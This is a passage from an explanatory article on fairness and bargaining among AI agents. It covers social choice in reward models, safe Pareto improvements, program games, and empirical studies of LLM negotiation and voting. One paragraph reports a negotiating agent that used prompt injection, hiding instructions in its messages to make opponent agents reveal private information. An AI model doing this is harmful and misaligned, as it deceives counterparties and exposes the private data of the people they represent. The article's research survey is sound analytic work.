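For the last row, the researchers trained the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, then used a score near the bottom of that range. This lowers the score of answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. The method nearly halved the preference for harmful answers and reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. These figures are for the reward models, which the researchers didn't use to train chatbots.

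### Protecting the worst-off

A cautious score gives extra weight to whoever likes an answer least. Developers could go further and train the model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, as the 2024 proposal MaxMin-RLHF does. To do so, they need to know more than which answer won each comparison. If each person compares only one pair, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some conditions on people's preferences.

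In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) offer a way to calculate how much must be given up to provide such protection. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. They define a model's impact as a list of how much more or less of each feature it delivers, on average, than tossing a coin for every decision would. Each person's gain over coin-tossing is the sum of the numbers in that list, using that person's weights.

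People's gains depend in a complicated way on a model's parameters but linearly on its impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the impacts a model can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, form a convex set with flat sides. Maximising a weighted sum of utilities over this set is a linear problem. A limit on how much any person or group may lose only removes part of the set.

For example, suppose a model faces two kinds of yes-or-no decision equally often. In the first, A prefers yes by 4 and B prefers no by 2. In the second, both prefer yes by 1, so all three rules in the table always choose yes.

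| Rule | Yes in the first kind | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 100% | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Highest sum with no one worse off than under coin tosses | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Best for the worst-off | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Protecting B from any loss reduces the total gain by a quarter, and making the worse-off person's gain as large as possible reduces it by half. A small group with extreme preferences could impose a similar loss on everyone else. These rules also require a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

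In this example, picking A or B at random to decide gives the same expected gains as the last row, and neither can benefit by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can produce the same expected impact as such a lottery, or come as close to it as we like.

### Separate models for separate groups

Often the system doesn't have to treat everyone alike. The admissions chatbot could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant and not mention it to others. Developers can group raters by demographics or by their choices, and fit a reward model to each group. In an earlier paper, Halpern and colleagues didn't group raters, but fitted a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with about 60% of the weight score that answer higher. The system can then show a user several answers, use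 the reward model that suits that user best, or pick one at random.

This approach respects minorities without making the majority give anything up. But each group supplies less data than the whole population, and a system that always gives people what they already like may narrow what they read and reinforce their existing views. Some people will also object to what the system tells others, as Prude objected to Lewd's reading.

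Giving each group its own model can't settle a dispute over a decision that affects everyone. For example, a hospital can't use a different kidney-allocation model for each group of patients, because each kidney can go to only one patient.

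## What if the agents disagree about what is fair?

When people share one AI system, its developer can choose how to combine their preferences, but independent agents have to choose a rule themselves and may disagree about that too. For example, when A and B divide their machine, A may hold out for 75% because that split maximises the sum of their utilities, and B for 38.2% because that split gives both the same gain. Their claims add up to 113% of the machine, so both get nothing. They can't settle this by applying a bargaining solution to the choice of rule, because they would first have to agree on which solution to apply.

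### Agents trained on different principles

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) use "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement about which principle should be used to choose among mutually beneficial agreements. They worry that firms might train negotiating systems separately, each with its own idea of a fair deal, and discover the mismatch only when the systems negotiate with each other.

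In one of their games, two players each choose one of two concerts and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the first concert | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both go to the second concert | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Maximising the sum selects the first concert, maximising the minimum selects the second, and maximising the product selects the coin toss. If the concerts were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, the players would be in symmetric positions, and every welfare function that treats them alike would select the toss.

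Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. Suppose the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), and player 2 insists on the second. A welfare function that treats the players alike scores (1, 11) the same as (11, 1). Both players do worse under (11, 1) than under (15, 10), so any such function that also respects Pareto improvements must score (15, 10) above (1, 11) and can't support player 2's demand.

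Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in several simple games and then matched agents from different pairs. These new pairs still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, but often failed to cooperate in the repeated concert game. They failed even with a learning algorithm that has no explicit welfare function, because some of the original pairs had settled on one concert and some on the other.

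In a harder game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They must cooperate to pick up some coins, which benefit one agent more than the other, but each can pick up certain other coins alone. Taking only the shared coins maximises the sum of rewards, while under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent can take some coins for itself. Each agent learned a cooperative policy for its welfare function and a punishment policy to use if the other seemed to cheat. The table gives scores for separately trained agents, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

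| One agent's welfare function | Other uses the sum | Other penalises inequality | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together. When their functions differed, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which function. The low score probably occurs because a disadvantaged agent that cares about inequality takes coins for itself, and a partner that maximises the sum punishes it for cheating. When the functions are swapped, the disadvantaged agent never takes the extra coins that its partner would have allowed, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

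Stastny and colleagues call an agent norm-adaptive if it accepts either function. Such an agent starts with one function from its list. When the other agent makes an unexpected move, it checks whether the move makes sense under another function on the list. If so, it picks again from the list instead of punishing the other agent. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

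Flexible agents are easy to exploit, though. One that accepts either function will end up using whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so its owner has a reason to make it stubborn too. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off can't be removed completely. In the concert game, suppose player 1 holds out for (4, 1) and player 2 for (2, 2), and that each policy is part of an equilibrium. Player 1 can't get more than 2, because otherwise it would have a reason to hold out against a partner who wants the second concert, and player 2 can't get more than 1 for the same reason. Agents that can't be exploited could therefore get (2, 1) at best, and without special care they may get much less.

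The experiments used small games in which each agent knew the other's rewards, and the researchers supplied the list of welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss the axioms behind each solution and agree on a principle themselves.

### Refusing some of the time

An agent can also compromise without rewarding stubbornness. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests accepting less than one's fair share only if the other agent also gets less than the fair deal would give it.

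Suppose one agent considers payoffs of (12, 12) fair, the other considers (11, 13) fair, and both get 8 if they don't cooperate. The first agent should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But both can accept (10, 11), because each agent then gets less than the other considers fair for it: the first gets 10 instead of 11, and the second gets 11 instead of 12. *Cooperative Oracles* later built a formal model on this idea, in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited.

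In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposes giving each agent what the other considers its fair share. The result here is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). An agent's idea of fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so the agent neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. One commenter points out that even a slightly spiteful agent would therefore exaggerate. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an agent that exaggerates lowers its own payoff.

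Yudkowsky later gave a version that uses random refusal. Suppose a proposer offers a responder a split of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer tries to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, which is less than it would get by offering an even split.

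| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts slightly less often than | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A responder that rejected every offer below $5 would also deter greed, but it would get nothing from a proposer that made such an offer anyway. A responder that refuses low offers at random gets something from these proposers, who may have a different idea of fairness. Honest disagreement still wastes money, though. If the proposer sincerely believes it deserves $6 and won't offer more than $4, the deal fails about one time in six.

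The same calculation works for threats. In the earlier example, threatening to use its harmful option benefited B only if A gave in more than about 38% of the time. A can therefore give in slightly less often than that without encouraging the threat.

To choose how often to accept an unfair offer, the responder needs to know the proposer's utility function. If the proposer's utility is the square root of its money, the responder can accept a $4 offer up to 91% of the time. But a proposer that only pretends to have this utility function would expect almost $5.50 from that offer, more than it would get from a fair split. A responder that is unsure of the proposer's utility function therefore has to refuse more often.

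### Programs that read each other

Random refusal deters greed only if the other agent knows about it before making its demand. Agents could reveal their policies by submitting programs that read each other's code, as in the earlier scheme for conditional disclosure. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised such program games in 2004. A program can use the other's code in any way to choose its action. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld mentions a useless but permitted program that cooperates only if the fifth character of the other's code is an "a".

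*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) shows what such programs can achieve in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without access to code, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, both get 2, and a player that switched to always defecting would get only 1. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use mathematical logic to design programs that can cooperate without being identical and never cooperate with a program that defects.

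This method can enforce almost any deal. Suppose A and B each submit a program that names a division of the machine and shares only if the other program names the same one. If both programs name x = 2/3, neither agent can gain by changing its program. The same is true if both name x = 0.01, because A would get nothing by asking for more. So programs that read each other can enforce a deal, but the agents still have to agree on which division to name.

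DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how such a disagreement can leave both sides worse off. In their example, two people each submit an AI program to arrange a meeting between them. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each person expects the other's program to demand its favourite slot but to give way to a program that always insists on its own. Each person's best reply is then a program that always insists. If both submit one, they don't meet, because each was wrong about the other's program.

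### Committing too early

An agent that commits to a demand first can force the other to choose between giving way and getting nothing, so both have a reason to commit as early as possible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that both lock in a demand for 60% before either sees what the other has done.

Committing to a demand can seem worth the risk. Suppose two agents split a resource evenly if neither commits. If only one commits, the other gives way and takes what is left, and if both commit, they get nothing. An agent considering a demand of 60% does better by committing if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other will commit to the same demand. With a demand of 90%, that chance only has to be below 80%. The larger demand justifies more risk because the agent gains more if the other gives way, and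 because it would get only 10% if it gave way itself.

If an agent that hasn't committed refuses unfair demands at random, committing to demand 60% no longer benefits the other agent. But that policy of refusal is also a commitment, and it deters the other agent only if that agent learns of it before locking in its demand. Letting agents read each other's code makes both cooperative and aggressive commitments more believable, which makes the aggressive ones more attractive.

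### Making failure less costly

Agents that can't avoid every clash may still be able to make clashes less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider people who let representatives play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves each person at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played under those.

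For example, suppose two countries are likely to fight over territory worth 100. The first would win with probability 0.7, and war would cost each of them 20. On average, war is worth 50 to the first country and 10 to the second. They could tell their representatives to replace any war with a lottery that gives the first country the territory with probability 0.7. The lottery is worth 70 to the first and 30 to the second. If the representatives would have made peace anyway, the instruction changes nothing.

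This is safe only if the representatives bargain as they would have without the lottery. Making failure less harmful normally encourages agents to take more risks. In the example with demands for 60%, suppose that a clash gives each agent 30% instead of nothing. Committing is then worthwhile if the chance that the other agent commits is below 50%, rather than 20%, so clashes may become more common. The agents therefore also have to commit to bargaining as if a clash were still as harmful as before.

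A surrogate goal can protect an agent from threats in a similar way. The agent gives itself or its successor a new goal that the original agent doesn't care about, and makes it slightly more important than the goal others might threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

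Suppose B threatens to corrupt A's data, which would be a loss of 0.3 for A. A could adopt a dislike of a certain meaningless message appearing in a log file, and count its appearance as a loss of 0.31. B now gets slightly more from threatening to write the message than from threatening the data. If the talks fail and B writes the message, A's data is still intact, so A has lost nothing by its original values.

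Under Nash's solution, the stronger threat lowers A's share of the machine from 56.7% to 56.3% when the agents reach a deal. A can make this loss as small as it likes by making the two dislikes almost equal. But B must believe that A's new dislike is real, and A must give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as it would to threats against the data. Giving in less readily would lead B to threaten the data instead, and giving in more readily would invite more threats. Writing the message must also be no worse for B than corrupting the data.

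Players other than representatives may also be hard to predict. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) apply similar reasoning to someone who picks which game a group of agents will play, without assuming which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Safe Pareto improvements don't end the disagreement about fairness, because there is usually more than one safe Pareto improvement and the agents can disagree about which to choose. In the territorial dispute, the first country might accept only a lottery that gives it a 70% chance of winning, while the second insists on even odds. If neither gives way, they go to war as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

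### What agents can guarantee without agreeing

DiGiovanni and colleagues partially solve the selection problem for self-interested agents by using programs that can renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both agents followed their original plans. If the result is inefficient, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both agents as the original result. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both agents. Otherwise, they follow the original plans.

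Under certain conditions, each agent gets at least as much as it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. The economist Matthew Rabin had earlier called this pair of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them. Each person's least favorite of these is worth 1 to them, so the guaranteed minimum is (1, 1), which they can get by meeting in slot 3.

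Suppose both programs insist on their own slots, so the original plans lead to (0, 0). The first person's program can add every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first person at least 1. On a plot of the two people's payoffs, these outcomes lie on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Both people do better in all of these outcomes than at (0, 0), and none gives the second person more than 1, so the second person has no reason to bargain harder in response. The first person therefore loses nothing by adding them. By the same reasoning, the second person can add the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two lines meet at (1, 1), so the programs choose slot 3.

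The first person might hesitate to offer more if they still hope for slot 1. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is worth 2 to each person, but if the first person's program also accepted this, the second person would have a reason to reject slot 1 and hold out for the toss. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee can't be improved without stronger assumptions, since agents with some plausible beliefs would have no reason to accept more than this minimum.

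Each program's set must also depend on how the other program chooses its own set. An agent that always offered (1, 1) might end up with (1, 1) even when its partner would otherwise have agreed to something better for the agent. With conditional sets, the agent can limit that offer to cases where it would do no better without it.

The result requires several other conditions:

- The agents know each other's payoffs for every outcome, and what programs each could submit.
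- They submit their programs independently, and each program can read the other.
- No agent expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
- An agent that expects the same payoff from a larger and a smaller set of acceptable outcomes chooses the larger one.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are better for both agents than the original choice, the rule for choosing from it must not leave either worse off.

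The agents have to use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, but they don't have to predict each other correctly or use the same bargaining solution. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice of rule needn't start another dispute, because an agent that dislikes the rule can get the same result by changing which outcomes its program accepts.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the conflict. In the concert game, the guarantee is (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues found for agents that can't be exploited. When A and B divide the machine, the efficient outcomes include giving all of it to either agent, so each agent's minimum is 0 and leaving the machine idle already meets the guarantee. If failed negotiation also destroyed A's data and left A at −0.3, the guarantee would protect the data. The guarantee is most useful against disasters that are worse for both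 sides than complete surrender. Two nuclear powers that would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated could use it to avoid annihilation, but they might still fail to reach a good agreement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when agents commit one after another or have private information. An agent that moves first might reveal that it is weak just by offering to renegotiate. They also don't know how to build real AI systems that meet the conditions. The proof treats the two agents' decisions as independent, so agents that believe their choices are evidence about each other's choices need a different analysis.

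### Bargaining without an equilibrium

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) relaxes several of these conditions. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, first decide what commitments to make and then bargain over a resource. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and fallback plans for what each agent will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent follows its fallback plan, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

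During the first phase, the agents don't have to choose a complete program at once. Alice can commit to one restriction, such as never accepting less than half, and decide the rest later. She can hand her decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or spend time thinking and improving her ability to make credible commitments. She can also open or close the channels through which she learns about Bob's commitments.

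Alice can protect herself from pressure by closing the channel through which she would learn of Bob's commitments. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Bob may rush to commit to a high demand so that her program has to take it into account. If he knows that she won't see his commitment until she has made her own, he has less reason to hurry. But Bob can close his channel too, and both may then commit to incompatible demands.

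The model doesn't assume that Alice and Bob predict each other's commitments correctly or reach a Nash equilibrium. They also don't have to maximise expected utility, commit at the same time, or be able to read each other's source code. The model therefore allows for more kinds of failure than a standard program game, but it doesn't predict how often those failures would occur or which division the agents would choose.

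A commenter suggests that clashing commitments needn't destroy everything. Suppose two agents each commit to getting 51% of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so only 6% of the resource is wasted. The losses grow quickly as the demands increase. If both demanded 60% under the same kind of rule, each would end up with 20%.

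The model simplifies by assuming that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. Its author expects that relaxing these assumptions wouldn't change which ways of preventing conflict look most promising. Because the model has only two agents, it leaves out the reputation that an agent could gain by refusing unfair demands from many partners. It also leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers, who could train their systems to be cooperative before the systems meet.

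## How do today's AI agents negotiate and vote?

AI agents already negotiate over prices, leases and jobs, so we can compare some of the theory with what they do. The agents can miss the Pareto frontier, so that another deal would have been better for both, or they can reach it but divide the gains badly for one side. If an experiment reports only what one side earned, we can't tell which of these failures occurred.

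### Are a model's preferences stable enough?

An agent has a utility function only if its choices are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of language models' choices by repeatedly asking the models which of two outcomes they preferred. They fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted the choices better, and preference cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) became rare. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options.

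*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested leading models for cultural values and found that the results changed a great deal with the format of the questions. A good fit under one format therefore doesn't show that a model would choose the same way under another.

Models may also choose by habit when they have little reason to prefer either option. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, asked more than 20 models to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. When OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B reasoned for longer, it often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then fell back on a rule such as picking the first option in a randomly ordered list.

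If B chose between two divisions of the machine in this way, A could get the one it preferred by mentioning it first. B's choices then wouldn't reveal a utility function that a bargaining solution could use. Most negotiation experiments avoid this problem by telling the agents what to want.

### Better models get better prices

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's chat system without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

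Anthropic ran the same market four times but carried out the deals from only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

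Such differences affect only how the buyer and seller split the gains. Suppose the bike's owner would accept $30 and the buyer would pay $70. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of $40. At $38 the seller gets $8 of it, and at $65 the seller gets $35. Nash's solution would set the price at $50. Anthropic compared the models with each other, not with such a midpoint.

The Opus agents' extra deals could be evidence that they got closer to the frontier, since missing a worthwhile trade leaves both sides worse off. But Opus agents may have bought things that Haiku agents would otherwise have bought, which wouldn't raise the total by much. Anthropic also warns that the agents didn't make deals at random. If Opus agents found better opportunities, the price estimates overstate their advantage in haggling.

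The owners didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents might not realise they are losing out. The owners may also not have cared much about a few dollars on second-hand goods.

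An owner's instructions made less difference than which model the agent used. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to his colleagues. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, neither aggressive sellers nor aggressive buyers did significantly better than others, though the study had only 69 people and could have missed a modest effect.

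Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports the same pattern among employees at six offices who swapped books through agents. The company re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. 201 employees took part, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, a French news report. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to make sure everyone left with a book. The more considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Even so, ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02, while replacing Haiku with Opus raised it by 0.12. Scores run from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report.

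### What agents don't know about their owners

Anthropic also checked how well the agents in the book market understood the people they represented. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same books after chatting with them for about five minutes. On average, the two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

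Errors of this size limit what even perfect bargaining can achieve. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its owner would prefer the other's book. If each belief has a 61% chance of being right and the errors are independent, both owners gain in 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Yet the agents expect every swap to benefit both owners. They can therefore reach a deal that is Pareto-optimal under their guesses about their owners' preferences but far from optimal under the owners' actual preferences.

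This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. Opus's advantage over Haiku is also less certain than it looks, because Clubic reports that the scores came from a ranking Claude drew up. The figure of 0.12 shows that Opus got more of what Claude thought the owners wanted, but the advantage could be smaller by the owners' own rankings.

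In the earlier market, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. It had judged his taste very well from an interview of less than ten minutes, but a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. A longer interview or a check with the owner before closing a deal could prevent some mistakes of this kind. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with stockbrokers, who must pass exams, and suggest that agents may need certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

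### Closing a deal and profiting from it

Instructions can matter a great deal when every agent runs on the same model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other one, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. The other two scenarios, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so the agents could trade concessions, as C and D did.

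Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. In the lease and job negotiations, warmer agents earned more points for themselves, and their negotiations produced more points in total, because they reached agreement more often. When negotiations ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, while agents with more dominant instructions earned more.

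An agent can earn less per deal but more overall if it closes more deals. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal averages 40.5 points per negotiation. A colder agent that closes 70% and earns 55 points per deal averages 38.5.

Warmth therefore helped agents reach a deal instead of ending at the disagreement point. It doesn't seem to have helped them find better trades, because it had no significant effect on total points once they had a deal. Total points are an imperfect test of whether a deal is on the frontier, though, because a deal that gives one side nearly everything can have a low total even when no other deal would be better for both sides.

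Warm agents may have succeeded for other reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, and people who asked for a warm agent may also have written better instructions in other ways. The format also favoured agents that closed deals. Opponents' instructions were already final, so an agent gained no strategic advantage by rejecting poor terms. When agents learn about one another's policies, refusing some unfair offers can deter greed, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, and being agreeable might help less.

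Some agents used tactics that bargaining theory doesn't cover. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information. Bargaining solutions assume that each agent pursues its own utility throughout, which isn't true of an agent that obeys an opponent's instructions. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the winner of the competition combined standard advice on preparing for negotiations with methods specific to AI.

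### Competing for partners

An agent that does well against one opponent can fail in a market where it has rivals. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers pay carriers to move goods. They built nine kinds of negotiating program. Some followed fixed rules, some searched ahead or calculated the offer with the highest expected value, and some had learned by imitation or from rewards.

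Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A deferred acceptance algorithm then decided which agreed deals went ahead, with shippers preferring the cheapest deals and carriers the best paid. The total gain depends only on which shipments go ahead. Prices don't affect it, because a higher price gives the carrier exactly what it costs the shipper. The choice of carrier doesn't affect it either, because de Avila-Armenta and colleagues measure every carrier's margin on a route from the same reference price.

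One program had learned from rewards in isolated two-party negotiations. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it got a shipment in 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. This was a serious failure for the program's owner but not necessarily for the market, because with seven shippers and nine carriers, at least two carriers must go without, and the total gain is the same if a rival takes the shipment.

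Another program, trained against rivals, was like the warm agents in closing many deals that weren't always good. It found a partner more than 91% of the time in every market condition, but as a shipper it earned less than all eight of its rivals in two of the three. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced the low earnings to a mismatch between the inputs the program had seen in training and those it received in the tournament.

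The tournament also included nine language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Against the two strongest specialised programs, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, but the difference could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 70B ended up with a partner only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' workstation, so its result reflects the hardware more than the model's ability to bargain. Since all nine models ran on a single-GPU machine, the tournament is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

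Rankings of negotiating programs can depend heavily on the test. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a study by de Jonge in which MiCRO, a simple strategy that doesn't learn or try to model its opponent, outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of an annual negotiation competition by exploiting regularities in the test problems. They also cite a 2026 attempt to reproduce a benchmark for language models, which found the benchmark's rankings less objective than they had seemed.

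### Agreeing without talking

Aharon and colleagues used a game that separates reaching the frontier from dividing the gains. In the Bargaining Table, two players have positions on a board with several disks, each worth a number of points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

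Every outcome without a disagreement has the same total, so all these outcomes are on the Pareto frontier. The players fall short of it only when they disagree about a disk. Aharon and colleagues matched two sizes of GPT-oss with choices that university students had made in an earlier study, and instructed the models in several ways. The table shows average payoffs.

| Model and instructions | Human's payoff | Model's payoff | Total |
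|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters, basic | 18.8 | 28.5 | 47.3 |
| 120 billion parameters, basic | 32.0 | 28.5 | 60.6 |
| 120 billion parameters, cooperative | 32.9 | 29.1 | 62.0 |
| 120 billion parameters, greedy | 31.5 | 27.3 | 58.8 |

With basic instructions, the larger model came much closer to the frontier, but nearly all of the extra gain went to the humans. The rules partly explain this. If both players claim a disk and one gives way, the other's payoff rises by 120% of the disk's value, while the one that gives way only avoids its 20% penalty. When the larger model was instructed to be greedy, both sides earned less than under the basic instructions.

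The larger model and the humans split the total almost evenly, but this isn't good evidence for Nash's solution. The model performed much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest player, so the even split may just reflect where the disks were. The students' choices were also fixed in advance, so neither side could learn from the other or respond to a threat.

Players in this game rely on focal points, options that stand out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling used the idea to explain how people coordinate without talking. Focal points could help agents that disagree about fairness, such as the separately trained agents that went to different concerts, but only if the same options stand out to all of them.

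Aharon and colleagues tested how well models coordinate, using 28 questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with humans on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. When asked to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, they did as well as humans or better. Models from the same family coordinated much better than a mixed group. The agents in Anthropic's markets were all versions of Claude, and those in the negotiation competition all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so agreement may be harder between agents from rival developers than it was in those studies.

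### Voting

Most experiments in which models vote use questions that have a right answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg et al., 2025) compared seven ways for groups of language models to reach a decision when discussing a problem. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules did better on tests of knowledge. In these experiments all the models are trying to find the same answer, as the three agents were when they voted on whether the backup was complete, but not when they disagreed over which job to run.

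A vote improves a group's accuracy only if its members make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes.

When models vote on what they prefer, both the voting method and the order of the options can affect the outcome. Yang and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLM Voting*, which repeated a human voting experiment with GPT-4 and Llama 2. If every model leans towards the first option, whoever orders the options can influence the result, like the person who set the order of votes in Condorcet's cycle. Shuffling the options separately for each voter would remove that power, but models with no preference among the options would still have none.

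### Whose interests?

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents pursued interests that someone else had given them, such as points, prices or an owner's taste in books. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would settle a conflict between their own values. An agent may not care about losing $10 of its owner's money, and one that did care might have more reason to make threats, lie about its preferences or bind itself to a demand. Anthropic also notes that it didn't make its first market especially competitive, so the lack of serious conflict there isn't very reassuring.

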